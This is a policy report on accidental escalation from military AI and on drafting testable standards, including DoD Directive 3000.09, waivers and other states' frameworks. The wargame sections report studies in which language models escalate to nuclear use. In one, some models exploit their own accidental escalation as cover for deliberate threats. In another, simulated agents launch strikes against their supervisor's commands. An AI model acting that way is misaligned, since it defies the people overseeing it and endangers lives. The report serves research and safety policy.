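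Iran accused the United States of shooting deliberately but did not retaliate militarily at the time. It had been at war with Iraq for almost eight years, had lost several vessels in a battle with the US Navy that April, and accepted a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks after the shooting. A less exhausted government might have retaliated, so the case is weak evidence that such accidents pass without escalation.

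### Uncrewed vehicles in contested areas

In US Navy tests off California in 2025, uncrewed boats twice behaved unexpectedly. On 23 June a support boat was towing a GARC, a 16-foot drone boat, when the GARC suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard for help, as DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported.

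Accounts of the cause differ slightly. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports that a participant accidentally sent a command that started the engine. According to a press account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock keeping the boat out of autonomous mode. The boat then turned and headed for the towboat, for reasons that remained unclear, and another captain had to steer his own vessel between the drone boat and the man in the water.

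A few weeks later, one drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World, attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. Part of the problem was poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that made them autonomous. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product.

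These accidents involved autonomy software. The faults were an unlocked mode and systems that did not communicate properly, and neither report lists a machine-learning model's misjudgment as a cause. Neither accident could escalate, because both happened in American waters and involved only American boats. If the towboat had been a foreign patrol boat, the first accident would have looked like a ramming attack.

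The boats have since moved much closer to other states' forces. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that the Navy used GARCs in a NATO exercise in the Baltic in June 2026, and that in July American forces used sea drones in combat for the first time, sending three Corsairs against an Iranian naval base. After that strike, an Iranian crew that sees such a boat accelerate towards it has good reason to assume it is under attack.

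### False warning of attack

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The system was automated but did not use AI in the modern sense.

Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also had a few minutes to think. Relations were extremely tense, as the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. An officer who trusted the computer more might have reported the warning to his superiors as genuine. They might still have dismissed it, so nobody knows how close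 the world came to war.

Modern software could remove some of those reasons without malfunctioning. Suppose a warning system combines satellite and radar data and shows the officer a single figure, such as a 94 percent chance of attack. The officer can no longer see that the satellites have detected missiles but the radars have not. The entry on the hazard list should therefore include the display as well as the sensor, and a tester could feed the system conflicting data to see whether the officer notices.

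### Systems that react to each other

A third Patriot incident in Iraq is a small example of one system's error triggering an attack by another. Fox News and Trench Art describe how a battery's radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot responded by bombing the radar. The pilot's response was reasonable, since a radar that tracks an aircraft may be about to guide a missile into it.

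With software on both sides, the exchange could be much faster. Suppose each navy's vessels have five levels of readiness and open fire at the fifth, and each vessel's software goes one level above the other side's within two seconds. If a false alarm moves one vessel to level one, one of the vessels opens fire within eight seconds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists decision times measured in hours as one of the conditions that kept Cold War proxy conflicts from turning into wars between great powers.

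No public record describes a military clash between automated systems reacting to each other, but something similar has happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive US share prices down by several percent in minutes. The slide in a key futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Two navies in a strait have no exchange to impose a pause, so each has to build one into its own systems. A pause may add little risk for a patrol vessel, but a ship defending itself against missiles may not have five seconds to wait.

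The hazard is hard to test for because each side's software can pass every test on its own. A navy can test its vessels against copies of themselves and against simulated opponents with many different rules, but it doesn't have the rival's software, so it can't check which simulation is accurate.

### Decision support that favours escalation

There are no well-documented accidents involving advice from AI, so most of the evidence comes from wargames in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders or advise them. The results vary enormously, largely because the games are so different from one another.

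Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

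Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried it only in crises without deadlines would have called it cautious.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and only that player learned that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action that an accident escalated. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that its unintended escalation gave it cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Payne chose the accident rate, which is not an estimate of any real-world rate, but the game shows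 how a rival that sees only the action can mistake an accident for a deliberate choice.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected results similar to Payne's but did not get them at first. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states still avoided war. Nuclear weapons were used only in the third version, in which League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the assigned goal matters more than the model's own tendencies. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so they could not tell which difference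 mattered.

Rates were much lower in a large benchmark of single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and chose nuclear use in under 2 percent.

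Part of the gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players choosing on each. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of such games would include it. The rest probably comes from the games themselves, in which moves provoke countermoves and players can lose. For a headquarters that would consult its software dozens of times in a crisis, the rate per crisis is more useful than the rate per answer.

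The benchmark's most worrying result for a commander may be the models' inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

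Even the language in which a model is used can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models 30 times in each combination of language and scenario, with a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. The test was a board game in which launching guaranteed victory, so the rates mean little outside it. The difference between languages matters more, because an alliance could test a system in English and get different advice from it in another member's language.

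Framing has a similar effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while emphasising legal and other norms strongly reduced escalation. The operating envelope of a decision-support system should therefore cover the languages, goals and deadlines that its users will give it.

### Whether simple instructions can reduce the risk

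If wording can make a model more likely to escalate, it can presumably also make it less likely to. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this with a wargame from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In the original game, eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over 14 days, with one model playing all the countries in each run. All five models tested, including GPT-4, showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but the game is still useful for testing.

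Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each condition ten times. They scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Condition | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, high randomness | 6.37 | |
| Asked to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Randomness reduced almost to zero | 3.33 | −48% |
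| Asked to think about de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | −57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. Asking the model to use the idea of de-escalation evidently worked better than telling it about escalation.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower claim, that a simple change of settings can make a large difference and that testers should try it. They used one small model and one starting scenario. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, which matters because restraint can fail too. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was consistently restrained and lost every match against the other models, which learned that they could coerce it.

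Reducing randomness also makes a model more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model's decisions. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, and it also chose nuclear use most often. Commanders can't count on a model to follow instructions either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Instructing a model to be careful is a useful first layer of protection, but a system that can trigger physical actions also needs a safeguard that the model's output cannot override.

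### What a simulation can show about real command

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about language models but very little about how people would run a nuclear crisis. Human wargames are valuable largely because the players bring professional habits and fears and can explain their decisions afterwards. Panda and Reddie find the models' escalation unsurprising because the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats much more than backing down.

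They are right about human crises, but a hazard list is about the software, and wargames can reveal which conditions lead a model to escalate, such as a deadline or an order to win. They can also show whether a new version behaves worse than the last one. Officials cannot use a game to determine how often a headquarters using the model would escalate, because real commanders have staff, allies and secret information, and they can ignore the model's advice. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, makes a similar distinction. He recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test models but holds that passing one does not show that a model is safe for consequential use. He also warns about letting a language model act as referee, since the same kind of software then decides both what a country attempts and what happens as a result.

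A better test of a decision-support system would give two groups of experienced officers the same simulated crisis and let only one group use the software. Comparing the groups would show how the software's advice affects officers' decisions, including whether they follow it when it is wrong. The experiment would need to include training, because *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that AI-specific training can reduce automation bias.

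### When nothing malfunctions

Most of the hazards discussed so far involve malfunctions, which testing is good at finding. Testers compare the system's behaviour with its specification, and engineers fix any discrepancies. Behaviour that alarms a rival but meets the specification is harder to catch, because the system still passes its tests.

Suppose the designers of the vessel in the strait mount its best camera on its gun, a common practice that saves weight. The vessel then has to point the gun at a patrol boat to watch it. It may track every boat perfectly in trials, but the crew of a real patrol boat would see a robot aiming a gun at them. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this problem. The designers could add a second camera away from the gun, or the vessel's operators could announce that the gun is unloaded in peacetime, though the rival may not believe them.

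In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected the rocket, which resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea far from Russia. Historians disagree about how dangerous the moment was, but the rocket and the radar both worked, so a more reliable rocket would not have prevented the alarm.

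To find such hazards, an official can recruit people to play the rival. They should see only what the rival's sensors would pick up, with no explanation of the vessel's mission, and write the report they would send to their superiors. If half of them describe routine surveillance as preparation for an attack, the behaviour belongs on the hazard list even if the software works as designed. The method is imperfect because a navy's own officers tend to share its view of itself, so the players should include people who have studied the rival's forces closely, and preferably some who have served alongside them.

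Sometimes a commander wants to alarm the rival. For example, an armed vessel cannot protect an oil terminal if nobody fears it. In such cases, the list should record that the alarm is intended, so that someone senior has to defend the choice and nobody later mistakes it for an oversight.

### From hazard to testable requirement

"The vessel must not mistake patrol boats for attackers" is a sensible aim, but nobody can test it as written because it gives no conditions and describes a mistake inside the software instead of an action a tester can observe.

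The official can start by working out how long an officer on shore would have to decide. Suppose the vessel recognises a boat at two kilometres in clear weather and may fire when an attacker comes within 500 metres. A patrol boat travelling at 40 knots covers those 1,500 metres in about 73 seconds. If the officer needs 45 seconds to look at the picture and decide, that leaves 28 seconds to spare. In rain, the vessel may not recognise the boat until it is 900 metres away, which gives the officer only 19 seconds. If the radio link is down, the officer has no chance to decide.

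The requirement could then say:

> If the link to shore has been down for more than five seconds, or if an approaching craft will reach the 500-metre line within 45 seconds of the vessel first recognising it, the vessel shall lock its gun within one second, broadcast a warning and move away. Releasing the lock shall require separate commands from two operators.

The two-operator rule exists because a single mistaken message was apparently enough to unlock the GARC. To test the other requirements, a crew drives a fast boat at the vessel at dusk and in heavy rain. The vessel's gun is unloaded, and engineers cut the link at moments the vessel's developers do not know in advance. A recorder on the firing circuit shows whether the gun could have fired after the one-second limit. If it could, the vessel fails that run. The number of runs it must pass has to be worked out statistically.

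This requirement prevents the shot when a mistake is most likely and nobody has time to correct it, even if the software gets no better at recognising patrol boats. However, a real attacker could jam the link and drive the vessel away from the terminal, so the navy would have to keep a crewed boat close enough to take over.

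## Writing the standard: coverage, requirements, review and waivers

A rule that one vessel's gun must lock when its radio link fails is specific enough to test, but a national standard has to work for hundreds of weapons, including some not yet designed. Its drafters must decide which systems it covers, what developers must show, who judges whether they have shown it, what happens when the software changes, and who may grant exceptions.

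The most detailed public model is the US directive of 2012, which the Pentagon rewrote as the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The 2023 text is the latest one publicly available, but a newer version may exist. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text had been published by early December, so the Pentagon either missed the deadline or has not released the new version. It had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without publishing the result, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days.

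### What the US directive permits

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not have to include manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous vessel to a particular strait for six hours, with orders to sink drone boats, could meet the requirement without approving any of the shots. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, makes clear that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop (a person who approves each attack), though many people believe otherwise.

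Even officials misstate what the directive requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise the engagement. In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, and the new targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

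A drafter could ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the French defence ministry's ethics committee in 2021 advised France to renounce. A ban is easy to understand, and a rival can quote it back at a government that breaks it. But a broad ban could rule out automated ship defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Requiring human approval may also achieve little if the person approving has learned to trust the machine, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

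The American wording has the opposite weakness. A tester cannot fail a weapon for lacking an "appropriate" amount of human judgment when "appropriate" is undefined. US officials left it undefined on purpose, because the right amount varies with the weapon and the setting. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the wording more concrete in June 2026. Its draft of the annual defence bill would require four things that a tester can check: supervision by an operator, a way to stop an engagement, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets.

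### Which systems the standard covers

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Unlike an autonomous weapon system, a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship an operator selected is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its seeker. This approach should stay useful longer than a list of technologies, but the classification depends heavily on what counts as selecting a target.

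The 2012 version did not define "specific target group." In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers the definition added in 2023 the most significant clarification in the new text. Under that definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model therefore does not count as semi-autonomous.

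Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. A drafter could avoid the problem by making every selection expire after a set time or outside a set area. For example, an officer guarding the oil terminal who selects three boats approaching from the north might have to select them again after five minutes.

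Many weapons can also do more than their owners allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which can recognise and track targets by itself, although the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if its owner intends it to have any autonomous mode. It is less clear whether the directive covers a weapon whose owner has no plans to use an autonomous ability that exists in its code, even though a wartime software update could switch that ability on. A stricter standard would cover any weapon that could select targets without new hardware, but it would require reviews of many weapons that nobody means to use that way.

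Definitions can also be so narrow that they cover almost nothing. In UN talks in 2018, China proposed five basic characteristics for the autonomous weapons it wanted states to discuss. Two of them were that the weapon cannot be stopped once it starts and that it can evolve beyond what people expect. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop. A national standard that borrowed this definition would leave out the vessel in the strait, because its owner can recall it whenever the radio works.

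### Software that advises instead of firing

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons, so it misses much of the hazard list. It covers mistaken targets well, but it covers uncrewed vehicles only if they carry weapons. It does not cover an unarmed drone boat that suddenly accelerates towards a foreign patrol, a warning system that reports a false attack, or a language model that advises a general to escalate.

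This gap matters more as headquarters adopt AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. That month Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the updated directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive covers the missile but not the software that recommends its target. If an officer has only a few seconds to accept a recommendation, that software may influence the outcome more than the missile's guidance system does.

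CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close much of the gap, but applied literally, it could send every map or database update to senior officials for review. The proposal would also miss a language model used to discuss strategy but not to find or strike targets.

Defining coverage by what the software produces would probably work better. The standard could apply to any system that identifies a target, reports that an attack is under way or recommends the use of force. It would not cover a logistics program that orders spare parts. The tests would have to include experienced officers, because the main danger is that a commander follows bad advice.

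Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 already requires a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to an overview by LawAI. How much the framework helps will depend on whether assessors examine only the model or also the people who rely on it.

### What developers have to show

Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask an operator if it cannot. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

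The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" such results, and Scharre describes the new wording as softer. It is also more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will behave in every situation. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The limit on area, new in 2023, may be the text's most useful requirement for preventing escalation. A vessel that misidentifies a patrol boat can do less harm if it must stop firing when it leaves its assigned waters. Engineers can also test this limit more easily than the software's targeting decisions, by steering the vessel across the boundary and checking whether its gun can still fire.

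Several other requirements address the kinds of failure that have caused past accidents. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and displays readily, which the crew of the *Vincennes* arguably could not do under stress. Before a weapon is fielded, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and they cover weapons that are exempt from senior review.

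The main aim of all this is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The shot in the strait fits this definition if the vessel mistook the patrol boat for an attacker. If the admiral had ordered the vessel to fire at anything within 500 metres, the shot would not fit, even with the same four deaths, because the vessel would have attacked what its commander told it to attack. The directive therefore targets accidental escalation and does little about inadvertent escalation. A drafter who wants to reduce both needs another requirement, such as a report on how people playing the rival interpreted the weapon's behaviour in trials.

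### Process rules and numerical limits

The directive specifies what work developers must do and who judges it, but it sets no figure for how often a weapon may fail. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

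American rules for nuclear weapons include numerical safety requirements. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. These limits became known as the Walske criteria.

| Circumstances | Event | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion over each weapon's lifetime |
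| Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or plane crash | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | Nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million |

Nobody can test a weapon a billion times, so engineers relied mainly on design. They placed several barriers between an accident and a detonation and estimated how often each would fail. If three independent barriers each fail one time in 1,000, all three fail together one time in a billion.

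This multiplication works only if the barriers are independent. If one accident in 100,000 causes a fire that defeats all three at once, that risk alone is ten times the limit for accidents. Engineers therefore added components that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. However, some designs that predated the limits and fell short of them stayed in service into the 1980s.

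A navy could derive a limit for its robot boats in a similar way. Suppose it has ten armed vessels, each of which meets ten harmless craft a day, and it will accept one mistaken shot in ten years. The fleet would have 365,000 such encounters in that time, so the limit would be one mistaken shot per 365,000 encounters. Software that fires on one harmless craft in 200 would fall far short of that. Adding a separate gun lock that wrongly allows a shot once in 2,000 times would reduce the rate to one in 400,000, which meets the limit. But if the lock depends on the same camera as the software, rain could defeat both at once, and multiplying their error rates would no longer be valid.

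Numerical risk limits are harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear detonation is easy to define, but people can disagree about which approaching boats are harmless. The number of encounters can also double in a week when a crisis starts. Developers who know the exact test may tune their software to pass it. Even so, setting a number requires somebody to decide in advance how much risk to accept. The phrase "acceptable levels" leaves that decision to the officials who approve the weapon, and they may make it after seeing the results and spending most of the budget.

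Some numerical rules concern people instead of failure rates. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, recommends that the law give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, except for time-critical defensive systems. This rule is easy to test, and it would prevent operators from approving targets as fast as they can press a button. But a boat travelling at 40 knots covers only about 100 metres in five seconds, and the officer in the earlier example needed 45 seconds. Designers might also treat the minimum as the normal allowance.

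A sensible standard would probably use process rules for the software's decisions and numerical requirements for simple physical functions such as gun locks, boundaries and time limits. The directive already partly follows this approach by calling for concrete, testable requirements for every non-AI part of a weapon.

### Who decides

The team that builds a weapon knows it best, but it has a deadline. Independent testers have less reason to hurry, though they cannot easily judge whether a diplomatic risk is worth taking. Senior officials can weigh both, but they have little time and depend on what their staff tell them.

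For certain autonomous weapons, the directive adds a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research under secretary joins them for the first and the acquisition under secretary for the second.

The early review examines the design, the plans for testing and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. By the later review, officials should have test results, trained operators and a way to monitor the weapon in service. Reviewing twice is worthwhile because some mistakes are easy to fix only at the start, such as a camera mounted on a gun, which takes an afternoon to move while the vessel is still being designed.

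Neither list includes a question about how a rival might interpret the weapon's behaviour. The under secretary for policy could raise the subject, and war is plainly a possible consequence of an unintended engagement. But busy officials tend to answer the questions they are given, so a drafter concerned about escalation should add one about a rival's interpretation.

The exemptions matter as much as the review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need review, and neither do autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers. The directive also exempts several kinds of defensive weapon that target equipment, not people, if an operator supervises them and can intervene. One of these exemptions covers the defence of bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

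Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels. Scharre explains that before 2023 the Pentagon needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on such a vessel. It no longer does, and this exemption is not limited to sudden or overwhelming attacks. An American version of the vessel in the strait could therefore probably skip senior review if its gun was there to protect the vessel and an officer on shore supervised it. The patrol boat would presumably count as equipment, even with sailors on board. The developers would still have to test the vessel and record why it was exempt.

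The argument for these exemptions is that militaries have used automated defences for decades and that such weapons fire only when something approaches. This is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles in the open ocean, but in a disputed strait, defensive guns are the weapons that a rival's patrols will encounter. A drafter could keep the exemption for missile defence and withdraw it wherever crewed foreign vessels are likely to come within range.

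### How often the United States has used senior review

Little is known about how often officials have carried out a senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either no weapon had met the conditions or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Scharre's notes suggest a third explanation, that some weapons may have gone unexamined. Under the 2012 version, staff did not know where to send a request, and nobody buying a weapon had to check whether it needed review.

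The 2023 version specifies where staff should apply, creates a working group to advise them and requires buyers to document every exemption. That August, a senior official told reporters that the process had started but gave no details, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon has declined to discuss individual weapons, and no later public count has appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a senior review has ever stopped a weapon or changed its design.

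Congress should be better informed, since the law requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. To show that its review is real, a government could publish how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and sent back for changes each year, without naming them.

A legislature can also write the review into law, as the Senate committee's draft would. Officials could then not remove the review by reissuing a directive, but a badly drafted rule would take longer to correct. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. By mid-November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

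### What happens after a software change

Running a full set of trials for every update would leave a navy with outdated software. A drafter could let developers decide what to retest, which is faster, but developers may not notice that a small change has affected something else.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, the directive requires enough further testing of each change to show that critical safety features still work, with automated tools used wherever feasible. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in that state. A weapon that has been through senior review needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval.

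For the vessel in the strait, a correction to the software that records fuel use might need only an overnight run of automated tests. Retraining the software that classifies boats is a bigger change, because a model can get better at recognising fishing boats in winter but worse at recognising patrol boats at dusk. The developers would have to repeat the sea trials in rain and poor light. If the navy moved the vessel to a strait crowded with ferries, it would need a new review even though the code hadn't changed.

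The directive rightly uses the version that officials approved as the baseline for judging a modified weapon. If developers compared each version only with the previous one, twenty small changes could produce a very different weapon without triggering a review. But the directive does not define a substantial difference, and the armed service that owns the weapon is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. A clearer rule would list changes that always require review, such as any change to what counts as a target, when the weapon may fire or what the operator can stop.

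AI tools that write software make updates more frequent. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires people to review any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This review is useful for ordinary code but helps little with a retrained model, because a person cannot read millions of numerical weights and see how the vessel will react to a patrol boat.

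A September 2026 memo bars the military services from repeating a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This prevents several offices from doing the same work, but someone still has to check whether each change creates new risk.

### Who may grant exceptions

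A standard with no exceptions may not last long in a war. If an enemy begins using a new kind of drone boat and the only defence is three months from completing its tests, commanders will want it immediately. Without a legal way to get it, they may ignore the standard altogether. But if waivers are easy to get, managers whose programmes are behind schedule will claim urgency to obtain them.

The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The 2012 version joined the officials' titles with "and", which suggested that they all had to ask, but Scharre points out that the new version uses "or". The waiver applies only to the review, so developers must still test the weapon, but no senior official has to confirm that they did so properly.

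The directive does not define an urgent military need or set an expiry date for waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both the waiver and the secrecy of the reviews. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, and to give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

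Some proposals would let officers closer to the fighting grant exceptions. ARI, for example, would let operational commanders waive its five-second rule. Commanders understand the immediate danger best, but they are also under the most pressure and may know little about the diplomatic situation. A drafter can address both concerns by approving a few narrow exceptions in advance, such as automatic fire at incoming missiles, and sending every other request to a minister.

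The waiver clause might read:

> The defence minister may waive senior review for one named system in one named area for up to 90 days. The request shall list every condition in which the system is untested, and operators shall receive the list before they use the system. No waiver shall cover the gun lock or the rule for a lost radio link. The minister may renew a waiver once.

The clause limits renewals because a temporary exception can easily become permanent. After 180 days, the navy must withdraw the weapon unless it has passed its review. The clause also protects the safeguards that matter most when testing is incomplete. If the navy fears jamming in wartime, it should ask for a different rule on lost links and test that rule before relying on it.

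### How other states have answered the same questions

Britain, India and Japan have each issued different rules for military AI since 2024. India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) in October 2024. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024, and Japan's defence ministry published its guideline on responsible AI in equipment research and development in June 2025.

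| Choice | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UK JSP 936 | India's ETAI framework | Japan's guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | AI throughout defence, including decision support | AI systems for the armed forces | Defence equipment that uses AI, during research and development |
| What developers must show | Sufficient confidence from realistic tests; few unintended engagements | Safety, reliability and respect for five ethical principles, in proportion to risk | Reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy | For high-risk equipment, legality and human involvement, then technical soundness |
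| Who decides | Three senior officials, twice, unless the weapon is exempt | More senior people as the risk rises; each main defence organisation names a responsible AI officer | No dedicated senior approval publicly known | Ministry reviewers, for high-risk equipment |
| Software changes | Further tests; new senior review for substantial differences | Monitoring and reassessment throughout the system's life | No specific trigger for review publicly known | Main focus on development, so less attention to updates in service |
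| Exceptions | Deputy secretary may waive senior review | No equivalent waiver publicly known | No equivalent waiver publicly known | No equivalent waiver publicly known |

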